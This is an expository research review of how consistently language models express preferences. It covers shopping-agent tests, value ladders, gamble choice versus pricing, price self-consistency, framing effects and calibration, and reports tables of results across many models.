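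"Best" rises and "worst" falls only if the value part is larger than the shared part. Requiring a model to be self-consistent across evaluation words therefore follows the same logic as the rule for flip pairs, where a preference persists after the flip only if z is larger than b. Model B shows why a value part above zero isn't enough by itself, because almost all of the change in its probabilities has another cause.

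If the model picks an option instead, the researcher can use the same 36 prompts, once with "Which is best?" and once with "Which is worst?" A model that always answers A3 will seem indifferent to value, so the researcher should also count the picks by label and by position. A model that prefers higher values would pick the 20 disproportionately often under "best" and the 5 disproportionately often under "worst".

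Yes/no questions need more versions. The table names the options by their points to make the pattern easier to see, but a real prompt would show them under their labels.

| Question | Follows value | Affirms everything | Affirms anything about the 20 | Favours whichever is named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the 20 better than the 5? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the 20 worse than the 5? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
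| Is the 5 better than the 20? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the 5 worse than the 20? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Answers that put the 20 above the 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

All four imaginary models answer the top question correctly. Only the model that follows value still favours the 20 when the answers are combined, with a z of 1 compared with 0 for the others. To rule out the remaining biases, the researcher would also vary which label has the 20, which option the prompt lists first, which letter means "yes" and which letter comes first. Each of these four factors has two settings, so a single pair of payoffs needs 4 × 2⁴ = 64 prompts.

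The size of the payoffs matters too, because a large gap can hide a bias. Huang found that pulls were strongest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided and almost vanished where its stance was firm. An S-shaped curve describes this pattern:

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance, m is the strength of the irrelevant factor, and s controls how gradually the answer changes with the stance. Suppose m and s are both 0.3. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two forms give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so b is 0.46. If it has a firm stance (θ = 1), they give 0.99 and 0.91, so b falls to 0.08 even though m hasn't changed. In Huang's data, Gemini 3 Flash had small average pulls largely because it was close to undecided on three of the 18 dilemmas, and the fitted curve suggested much larger underlying pulls.

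Any model that uses the points at all will probably choose firmly between 5 and 20 points. That makes this choice a good test of whether value influences the answer, but a poor test of whether labels and positions do. The same prompts with 19 and 20 points would make the irrelevant factors easier to detect. With 20 points on both sides, z should be zero once everything is balanced, and any remaining tendency to pick one label, position or answer word can't come from value.

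## Choices in which one option is plainly better

People who let a language model shop or invest for them see what it picks, but not how likely it was to call each option "best". Counting picks also shows how often the model misses the better option. The points test does not measure this, since a correlation of 0.3 shows only that the points influence the model's use of a word. The count includes mistakes at every stage, from misreading the options to being swayed by their order. However, none of the main studies of such picks also asked for the worst option, so they cannot show whether a model's preferences are consistent between "best" and "worst".

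Roberts and colleagues cite an early example, *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used the dictator game. The researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which preference to act on and checked whether the models divided the money accordingly. The models did poorly with less common preferences, such as altruism. A model that takes the larger sum here has been told to want it, so its choice is weaker evidence of a preference for higher value than an unprompted choice would be.

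### Identical products at different prices

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* covers both situations. The model sees a screenshot of a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four, and picks one. When the prompt named a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched, the OpenAI and Google models picked that product every time. In the other tests, the prompt asked only for something that would suit a typical person. All eight listings were identical, except that one was cheaper or had a slightly higher rating out of five. The other seven were therefore dominated options, and a model picking at random would choose one of them 87.5% of the time. The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose a dominated option.

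| Model | Best option 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

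Most mistakes occurred when the options differed only slightly. When ratings differed by 0.1 stars, GPT-4o did only a little better than chance, but its failure rate dropped to 7.3% when the ratings varied randomly from 3.0 to 4.5. Newer models generally did better on price, but Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on ratings.

Testing both price and rating is useful because the better price is the smaller number and the better rating is the larger one. A model that always picked the largest number would pass the rating test but fail the price test. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never failed either test.

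The study reports that errors fell further when all eight prices varied at random, which is true of Claude Sonnet 3.5 but not of Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 8.3% of trials when the prices had a standard deviation of 30 cents, compared with 0.5% for a single 1% discount. With that standard deviation, the average gap between the two cheapest of eight listings is about 17 cents, which is negligible for a washing machine, one of the products in the study.

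The models had to explain their choices, and their explanations for the wrong ones fell into three groups. In some, the model treated all the listings as identical, which was especially common with the 1% discount. In others, it recognised the best listing but gave no reason for choosing another. In the rest, it argued against the best listing, for example by calling its price a likely display error or saying that it preferred the "standard" price. A careful human shopper might also distrust an odd price. A failed trial doesn't always mean that a model has no preference for cheaper products, because it may have misread the screenshot. The points prompt avoids this problem by giving the values in plain text.

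To measure the effect of position, the researchers ran another experiment with eight different products, randomly varying their positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They scored each product by adding up the contributions of these features, and used the softmax formula to turn the scores into probabilities. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds by 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4, the move raised the odds as much as adding a quarter of a star to the product's rating. If all eight products were the same, the fitted formula predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row 27% of the time.

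GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini favoured the two right-hand columns. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Position also mattered when the models received the products as a text list, so the effect does not come only from how they process images.

The two experiments give very different estimates of how much ratings matter. In the fitted formula for Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 stars multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by about 1.63. If seven identical products each have a weight of 1 and a better-rated one has a weight of 1.63, the better-rated one has a 1.63/8.63, or 19%, chance of being chosen. In the actual test with otherwise identical listings, Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 71% of the time. A small difference apparently matters much more when it is the only one, so a model can do well when one option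 is plainly better and still be easily swayed in an ordinary shop.

### Choosing between two real products

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 50 pairs of real products. The products in each pair were from the same category and had similar prices and ratings. Each model had the two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart. In some trials, the researchers added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the pages. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same set of trials.

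A regression estimated how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. For o4-mini, having the higher rating added 81.2 points, which means it would pick the higher-rated of two otherwise equal products about 91% of the time. For people, the estimate was 5 points, which was not significantly different from zero and corresponds to picking the higher-rated product about 52.5% of the time. Ratings had a significant effect on 15 of the 17 models.

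| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price, ratings differ | Lower price, ratings equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +81.2 | +12.4 | +55.5 |
| o3 | +77.6 | +15.2 | +83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +64.7 | +30.2 | +93.2 |
| GPT-5 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +2.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| People | +5.0 | +9.4 | – |

Neither product in these pairs is necessarily plainly better. The higher-rated one might cost more, and someone who likes the look of the lower-rated one makes no mistake by choosing it. The comparison with people therefore shows that the models rely much more on the numbers than people do, but it doesn't show that the models choose better products. Cherep and colleagues consider this reliance a bias and note that customer ratings are often a poor guide to objective quality.

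The last column covers a new set of product pairs with equal ratings. Price usually mattered far more in these pairs, which suggests that many models compare ratings first and use price to break ties. The products were also different, so equal ratings may not explain the whole increase. When the researchers made the prices equal too, the originally cheaper products lost their advantage, so the models had evidently been responding to the price itself rather than to some other feature of those products.

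Order also had a larger effect when the options were more alike, as in Huang's moral dilemmas. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, viewing a product first lowered the chance of choosing it by 2 percentage points in the original pairs, by 10.5 when the ratings were equal, and by 47.4 when the prices were equal as well. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product about 94% of the time even in the original pairs, much like the position lock seen with answer letters.

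Larger differences between the options did not have much larger effects. Doubling the price had only a modest effect, and an extra rating point rarely had a significant effect, except on Claude Sonnet 4. The models behaved more as if they were following a rule ("take the better-rated one") than weighing how much better it was. Picks are well suited to detecting such a rule, but a model that follows it will pick the better-rated option just as consistently when its advantage is tiny as when it is huge.

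### The same option, made better or worse

An option can also be plainly better without having a higher number. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from a 2025 study in which Mantas Mazeika and others concluded that models have coherent preferences and that larger models have more coherent ones. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three better and three worse versions of each statement by changing one property. The original and its six versions form a seven-step "value ladder".

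*Incoherent Values?*, a set of MINT slides from the researchers' laboratory, includes a ladder whose middle step is "A human is happy for ten minutes." At the bottom, the person feels only a faint flicker of contentment, and at the top, they are happier than they have ever been. After human reviewers checked the ladders, GPT-5.5 tested whether the steps were in a clear order, and 100 of the 146 passed.

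The researchers first compared the steps of each ladder with one another, in both orders. Across the models, 97.3% of answers favoured the better version. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, such as one about saving an alligator from death. Each comparison had 20 trials, half in each order. If pₜ is the share of trials in which the model prefers step t to the fixed statement, a coherent model should satisfy

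p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Making an option better should never make the model choose it less often. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 of these seven-point curves. On average, 40.5% of them fell at least once. The table gives the share for the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Wrong within ladder, no reasoning | Wrong within ladder, reasoning | Curves with a fall, no reasoning | Curves with a fall, reasoning |
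|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 24.0% | 19.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 1.4% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 29.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.3% | 5.8% | 28.1% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.6% | 0.8% | 45.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.2% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 41.8% |

Reasoning reduced the number of falls in five of the six models, most of all in GPT-5.4 Nano, but increased it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Model size did not reliably predict performance. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and Llama-3.1-8B, with falls in 40% of its curves, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

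Some falls are consistent with the model's other choices. If a model picks step 3 over the alligator in 80% of trials and step 4 over it in 75%, it still prefers both steps to the alligator. Its choices contradict one another if the share drops from above half to below half, because it then prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to the alligator, and the alligator to step 4. The 40.5% figure includes both kinds of fall, so the true rate of contradictions could be well below it.

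However, a flat curve can also pass, because if a model always chose the fixed statement, its curve would never fall. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58.0% of all its curves had a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Its results may therefore reflect firm opinions about the fixed statements as much as careful responses to the ladder.

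GLM-4.5 Base, a version of the model without chat training, had the worst result, with falls in 89.9% of its curves. The slides present this as strong support for the view that such models are a mixture of many characters, but much of the apparent incoherence may consist of small dips that would not have shown up in picks. This was the only model the researchers scored by its word probabilities. As with the two brands of nappies, a drop in probability from 60% to 55% would leave the model's picks at temperature zero unchanged. The trend was significant in 87.4% of its curves, and a steadily rising line fitted them about as well as it fitted any other model's.

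Even with these reservations, results on the two parts of the test differ strikingly. Models that almost always recognise the better of two versions often fail to apply that ordering when a third option is involved. The points test resembles the easier part, because its options differ only in points.

### Options that had been the best of their pair

When older models chose between two options, what each had previously been paired with could matter more than how much it paid. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, told models about eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The average payouts in the four pairs were $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After five rounds with each pair, the model had to choose between machines from different pairs. The prompt included every earlier payout and an instruction to win as much money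 as possible.

The revealing choices were between the better machine from a low-paying pair and the worse machine from a higher-paying pair, such as the $18 machine and the $21 machine. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine in 17% of 30 runs, and it chose the higher-paying machine in 13% of runs for each of the two similar choices with a $3 gap. But when the gap was largest, it chose the $33 machine over the $18 one in 90% of runs. Llama-2-70B chose the higher-paying machine about half the time when the gap was $3.

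The wording of the past results made a large difference. When each line also stated how much more one machine had paid than its partner, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine in just 3% of runs with a $3 gap. With the same wording, Llama-2-70B picked the $33 machine over the $18 machine only 6 times in 30. But when asked to estimate each machine's payout before choosing, both models chose the better machine in at least 80% of runs. So the models could work out the values from the record, but did not reliably use them unless asked to estimate them first.

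*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested four models on five tasks of this kind. Adding explicit comparisons to the record raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.5% on the original sets but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% on new combinations. The models showed a significant bias towards former winners in four of the five tasks with the comparisons, and in two without them. People show a similar bias in these tasks.

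### Reasoning models and gambles

The models in the slot-machine studies date from 2023 and early 2024 and answered without writing out any reasoning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models, comparing newer reasoning models with conversational ones. The study used three pairs of gambles and gave the same choices to 360 people. A gamble's expected payoff is the amount multiplied by its probability.

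| Gamble A | Gamble B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The researchers varied the order of the gambles and the kind of explanation they asked for, and described each gamble either by its probabilities or by a list of 20 or 100 past payouts. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the study classes as conversational, and 0.14 for people.

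None of these gambles is a dominated option. A cautious person can sensibly take the certain 3,500, so a low correlation does not necessarily indicate mistakes, whereas the shopping failures do. The models also did not have to price the gambles they chose between, which would have tested whether their preferences stayed the same when the task changed. Order should make no difference, but it strongly affected conversational models and had almost no effect on reasoning models.

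Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for much of the difference. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the other conversational models, while the math-trained version behaved like the reasoning models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the higher expected payoff, but it did not substitute for this training. Asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well.

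GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 also stayed close to choosing the option with the higher expected payoff when they saw only past payouts, whereas the leading conversational models strayed much further from it. This suggests that reasoning models would do better than GPT-4 Turbo on the slot machines. It doesn't test the same bias, though, because each list of payouts described a gamble currently on offer, so no gamble had a record of beating an option outside the current choice.

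One version of the experiment uses gambles that involve losses, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to asking for the worst option. A 33% chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 33, and a 34% chance of losing 96 is an average loss of 32.64, so gamble B is now the better choice. The better choice also changes in the other two pairs. A player who goes by expected payoff should switch gambles every time, just as a model should switch options when "best" becomes "worst". Reasoning models largely did so, but conversational models were much less consistent.

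Ge and colleagues measure this with the score

consistency = 1 − average of |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|

where p_gain and p_loss are the shares of answers that choose a given gamble in its two versions. By this measure, people were closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones. But the score compares overall shares, so it is perfect if half of the answers choose each gamble in both versions. People were less decisive as a group than any of the leading models, which may explain much of their apparent consistency. A model that tossed a coin would score 100% here, compared with about 50% on negation invariance.

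## Whether the ordering survives a change of task

A model that picks one gamble over another should also put a higher price on the gamble it picks. People often fail this test, as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first showed in 1971. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* describes a typical version, in which one gamble offers a high chance of a moderate prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer gamble but state a higher price for the riskier one.

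### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

In 2026 a researcher tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 keep the same ordering when the task changes. For example, a small business might have two sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job, and lead B has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job. On average A is worth $240 and B $280, so a cautious owner might prefer A and a bolder one B. A model contradicts itself if it recommends calling A first but, in a separate session, sets a higher selling price on B.

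The contradiction could cost money. Suppose a model that has B would swap it for A, but would buy or sell A at $230 and B at $270. A trader could give it A in exchange for B, buy A back for $230, and then sell it B for $270. The model would end up with B again and $40 less.

The experiment used 28 pairs of this kind, with equal or fairly similar average payoffs, and eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the model chose the gamble it preferred in one session and gave a selling price for each gamble in two further sessions. The 36 pairs, with three sessions each, were run with three prompt formats, two reasoning settings, ten repetitions and four models, for a total of 36 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 10 × 4 = 25,920 calls.

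Let c be the share of choices that favour the safer gamble, and v the probability that its price is higher than the riskier gamble's, with ties counting as half. Then

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

Here c(1 − v) is the rate of choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher, and (1 − c)v is the rate of doing the opposite. If c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, the inconsistency is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59. The table gives averages over the four models in the main prompt format.

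| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |

All four models became more consistent at the highest reasoning setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Longer visible answers can't fully explain the improvement, because Gemini's answers got slightly shorter. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a similar result by Tak and colleagues, who found that models widely violate the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, but less so when they reason for longer.

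The human kind of inconsistency was about four times as common as the other kind, whereas a model that chose and priced at random would produce both equally often. The total of 48.4% alone would not rule out guessing, because such a model would score 50%.

It is harder to tell whether the models' prices favoured the riskier gamble or were just erratic. The gap between the two kinds of inconsistency always equals c − v, which is 29.4 points at the lowest setting. A model that chose the safer gamble 82% of the time (c) and priced it higher 52.5% of the time (v) would reproduce the whole left-hand column. Its choices would show a clear preference and its prices almost none, as would be expected if pricing were a noisier task.

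The usual explanation for the human pattern, scale compatibility, is that people give more weight to whatever resembles the answer they have to produce. A price is in dollars, so the payoff counts for more in pricing than in choosing. This could reverse the order if, for example, each lead's score is w × (probability) + (1 − w) × (payoff as a share of $1,400). If w is 0.65 for choosing, A wins by 0.60 to 0.48. If w falls to 0.5 for pricing, B wins by 0.60 to 0.51.

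Evidence from people supports the idea that the units matter. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people on average valued riskier gambles more highly in money. When they were asked instead what probability of winning would be as good as the gamble, they valued the safer ones more highly, and the overall reversal disappeared. The 2026 experiment asked the models only for dollar prices, so it can't show whether they would do the same.

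### Do the prices fit one dollar scale?

Even without any choices to compare them with, prices can contradict one another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford and colleagues compared two kinds of price from six models: the most a user would pay for an item, and the change that would make two offers equally attractive. If the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, the answers for offers X and Y should satisfy

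change in Y's price = (most for Y − price of Y) − (most for X − price of X)

This example uses two flights and invented answers. Flight X costs $220 and the user would pay up to $300, a gain of $80. Flight Y costs $360 and the user would pay up to $400, a gain of $40. Y's price would have to fall by $40 to make the two offers equal, so the model should answer −40. If it answers −100, it is off by $60, or 21% of the average price of the two flights. An answer of +20 is also off by $60, but it does more harm because it implies that the user prefers Y. A program would then book X or Y depending on which kind of question it used.

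The models answered each of 300 questions 15 times. In 211 of 288 comparisons (73%), the two kinds of price differed by more than sampling error would explain, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Only 19 comparisons (7%) showed a reversal in which each estimate clearly favoured one offer.

| Model | Detectable mismatches (of 48) | Reversals (of 48) | Typical error, flights | Typical error, hotels |
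|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 | $17 | $109 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 | $8 | $104 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 | $15 | $106 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 | $11 | $128 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 | $18 | $198 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 | $18 | $247 |

The last two columns show how far a model's average answers were from the best possible single scale. To calculate them, Ford and colleagues gave each item the value that brought the model's answers closest to agreement, then measured the remaining error. This error was 2% to 5% of the price for flights, 2% to 6% for apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels.

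Qwen has the fewest detectable mismatches but the largest errors for both flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one run to the next, which makes a mismatch harder to detect, so a low count of detectable mismatches is not a good reason to trust a model's prices.

The comparison can't show which of two conflicting prices is closer to what a real person would pay. People are inconsistent about prices too, and Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so we don't know whether these models are any worse. The formula also leaves out budgets. A user with a $300 budget might value a flight at $400 but be unable to pay that much.

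Researchers can also infer a price from choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does this for a travel agent by having a model choose between hotel rooms at different prices. If a view increases the chance that the model picks a room by as much as a $20 discount does, the view is worth $20. This method doesn't ask the model for a price, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model's stated prices agree with its choices has to ask for those prices as well.

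### Picking a number when nobody asks for a good one

In the pricing tasks, an ordering that should carry over sometimes doesn't. An ordering can also carry over where it shouldn't, as when a model is asked for a typical value and gives one that leans towards the better end. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, tested this with an invented hobby called glubbing. They showed GPT-4 the hours that a hundred people spent on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D−, and they told GPT-4 to pick a sample number of hours.

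One version gave better grades for more hours, another gave better grades for fewer, and a third, the control, gave the best grades for hours near the mean. GPT-4 also reported the average in response to a separate prompt, as a check that it could work that out from the list. The table shows the mean of a hundred runs.

| Best grade goes to | Average that GPT-4 reported | Number that GPT-4 picked |
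|---|---|---|
| The most hours | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| The fewest hours | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Hours near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

The grades present the same hours to the model as better or worse, much as reversing an evaluation word such as "best" changes which option should rank first. Reversing the grades moved the picks by about 10 hours, so the grades influenced them. A tendency to pick large numbers could not explain this shift, because it would raise the picks in both versions.

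However, the picks rose by less than 2 hours when more was better and fell by more than 8 when less was better. Sivaprasad and colleagues found no significant shift when they left the grades out or assigned them at random, so a general liking for small numbers doesn't explain the larger drop either. When the hours clustered around 35 and 65 instead, the shifts were more even, with picks averaging 47.43 when more was better and 41.26 when less was better.

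Even the larger shift falls far short of the best value. With a bell curve of this width, the lowest of a hundred values would usually be below 10 hours, so a model choosing the value with the best grade would have picked a number much lower than 36.5. GPT-4's answer seems to combine what was common with what was good. "Pick a sample number" is slightly ambiguous, because it could mean "choose how long to spend glubbing". But other wordings gave similar results, and an explicit instruction meant to remove the bias did not remove it.

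Sivaprasad and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 500 real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. They asked for the average, the ideal and a plain estimate, each in a separate prompt. If the average is 4 hours and the ideal is 2, an estimate of 3 is on the ideal side of the average. They excluded quantities for which a prompt failed or the average and ideal matched. Of the remaining 444 estimates, 304 (68%) were on the ideal side. The share was higher in larger models and in those with chat training, reaching 78% in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the smallest Llama-2 model without chat training, it was 54%, which could be due to chance.

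These percentages may be somewhat too high because the calculation compares both the ideal and the estimate with the same reported average. If the ideal is close to the true average, a reported average that is slightly too high will be above the ideal and probably above the estimate too. The estimate then counts as leaning towards the ideal, although only the reported average was wrong. Averaging over ten runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The hobby experiment avoids it because the researchers set both the average and the grades.

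In a medical test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. For 26 of them, its estimate was on the ideal side of its own average, and the ideal was usually a faster recovery. A hospital that used such estimates to plan its beds would expect patients to leave sooner than they actually do. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier and answered without extended reasoning, so newer ones may be better at separating the typical from the ideal.

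### The same outcome as a gain or a loss

The description can also change while the task stays the same. Ge and colleagues used gambles with real losses, but rewording a gain as a loss doesn't change the outcomes, so the model should make the same choice.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses four scenarios, including an outbreak that threatens 600 people. The safe option keeps a third of what is at risk, and the gamble keeps either everything or nothing. In the outbreak scenario, the safe option is worded as 200 people certain to be saved in the gain version and 400 certain to die in the loss version. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, so both options save 200 people on average.

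Each model also did a version of the task in which it could read up to two, three or four information cards about the options before choosing. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option and how many percentage points lower that share was under loss wording.

| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to 2 cards | Gap, up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
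| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, loss wording moved four of the six models from a large majority of safe choices to a majority of gambles. It also weakened GPT-4o's and Gemini's preference for the safe option, but both still chose it most of the time.

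The table overstates the evidence from the cards that information closes the gap between gain and loss wording. Most of the cards' details counted against the gamble, such as extra side effects or delays, so they gave the models a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. Almost every model already chose it nearly all the time under gain wording, so these details would close the gap mainly by making the models choose it more often under loss wording. The version with cards also added a step in which the model chose what to read. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap nearly doubled from two cards to four, though the format was the same.

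For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario. The gain version states only that 200 people are saved, while the loss version states that the other 400 die, so the two may not seem exactly equivalent. The scenario also closely resembles a famous problem by Tversky and Kahneman, which may have been in the models' training data. Rephrasing the sentences while keeping the numbers and the type of wording moved the gap without cards by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which tested five model configurations, including GPT-4o, likewise suggests that models may have learned from human language how the effect of a frame varies with its setting.

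A change of wording can alter a model's answer without reversing it. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which seven models gave high-stakes advice. Stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases, but most of these changes were to or from "uncertain".

All six models in the table answered without reasoning. Ge and colleagues found that switching between gains and losses had little effect on reasoning models. Today's leading models usually reason before they answer, so the problem is probably smaller for them than these gaps suggest.

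### Near-ties, trade-offs and single differences

In the outbreak problem, both options save the same number of people on average, so the stated values favor neither. The wording may affect the choice only because the options are so close in value. A version in which the safe option saved 300 people would better test whether loss wording can also outweigh a clear difference in value.

The sales leads involve a trade-off as well as a fairly small difference. A has better odds and B has a larger payoff, so their order depends on how much weight each attribute gets. If A had both better odds and a larger payoff, a shift in attention from odds to dollars could not reverse the order. The eight pairs with a plainly better gamble tested this, and their rate of inconsistency was low. The models could therefore keep choices and prices consistent when there was no trade-off, although eight pairs are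 too few to show how often they would fail.

The prices Ford and colleagues collected allow another comparison. The hotel rooms differed only in star rating, while the flights differed in travel time and airline, and the apartments in size, commute, number of bedrooms and building type. The following totals combine the results of all six models.

| Items | Detectable mismatch | Mismatch of at least 25% of the price | Reversal |
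|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82 of 108 | 6 of 108 | 12 of 108 |
| Apartments | 68 of 108 | 3 of 108 | 6 of 108 |
| Hotels | 61 of 72 | 37 of 72 | 1 of 72 |

Hotels had almost no reversals, even though they had by far the largest disagreements over price and their offers involved a trade-off between rating and price. The star ratings were 0.5, 2.8 and 5, and the prices were $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so most offers were probably far enough apart that a large error wouldn't change their order. With flights, a much smaller error could change the order. The number of attributes can't fully explain the reversals, because apartments had more attributes than flights but half as many reversals. Closeness in value seems at least as important, but the experiment didn't vary it separately.

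In another test, Ford and colleagues changed only one feature, either the floor area of an apartment or the length of a flight. They asked for the value of the whole change, then split it into smaller steps, asked about each one and added up the answers. The total differed from the direct answer by 0.5% to 8% of the average price with two steps, depending on the model, and by 10% to 36% with sixteen. For example, a model might value a whole increase in floor area at $200 a month but each of sixteen smaller increases at $20, for a total of $320, so the larger apartment is worth more by either method.

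## What separates preference from knowing which number is larger

Someone who doesn't care about points can still see that 20 is more than 5 and complete "A3 is" with "best". A model that passes the points test may be doing only that, or something simpler. It might be more likely to write "best" after some names than others, or it might associate "best" with large numbers even when a large number is bad. These explanations predict different results, and small changes to the original prompt can test most of them.

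### How likely is "best" when no points are stated?

Suppose "best" has a probability of 0.02 after "A1 is" and 0.04 after "A3 is" when the prompt gives no points. When the prompt gives A1 5 points and A3 20 points, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.04. Stating the points made "best" 50% more likely after A1 and had no effect after A3, so the higher probability after A3 doesn't show that the model favours the higher value.

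Two papers from 2021 propose corrections for similar biases in GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would have given "Positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. The paper's method, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by its probability after an empty input such as "N/A". A real review that GPT-3 rates 60% positive then counts as negative, because the positive score is 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and the negative score is 0.40/0.382 = 1.05. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

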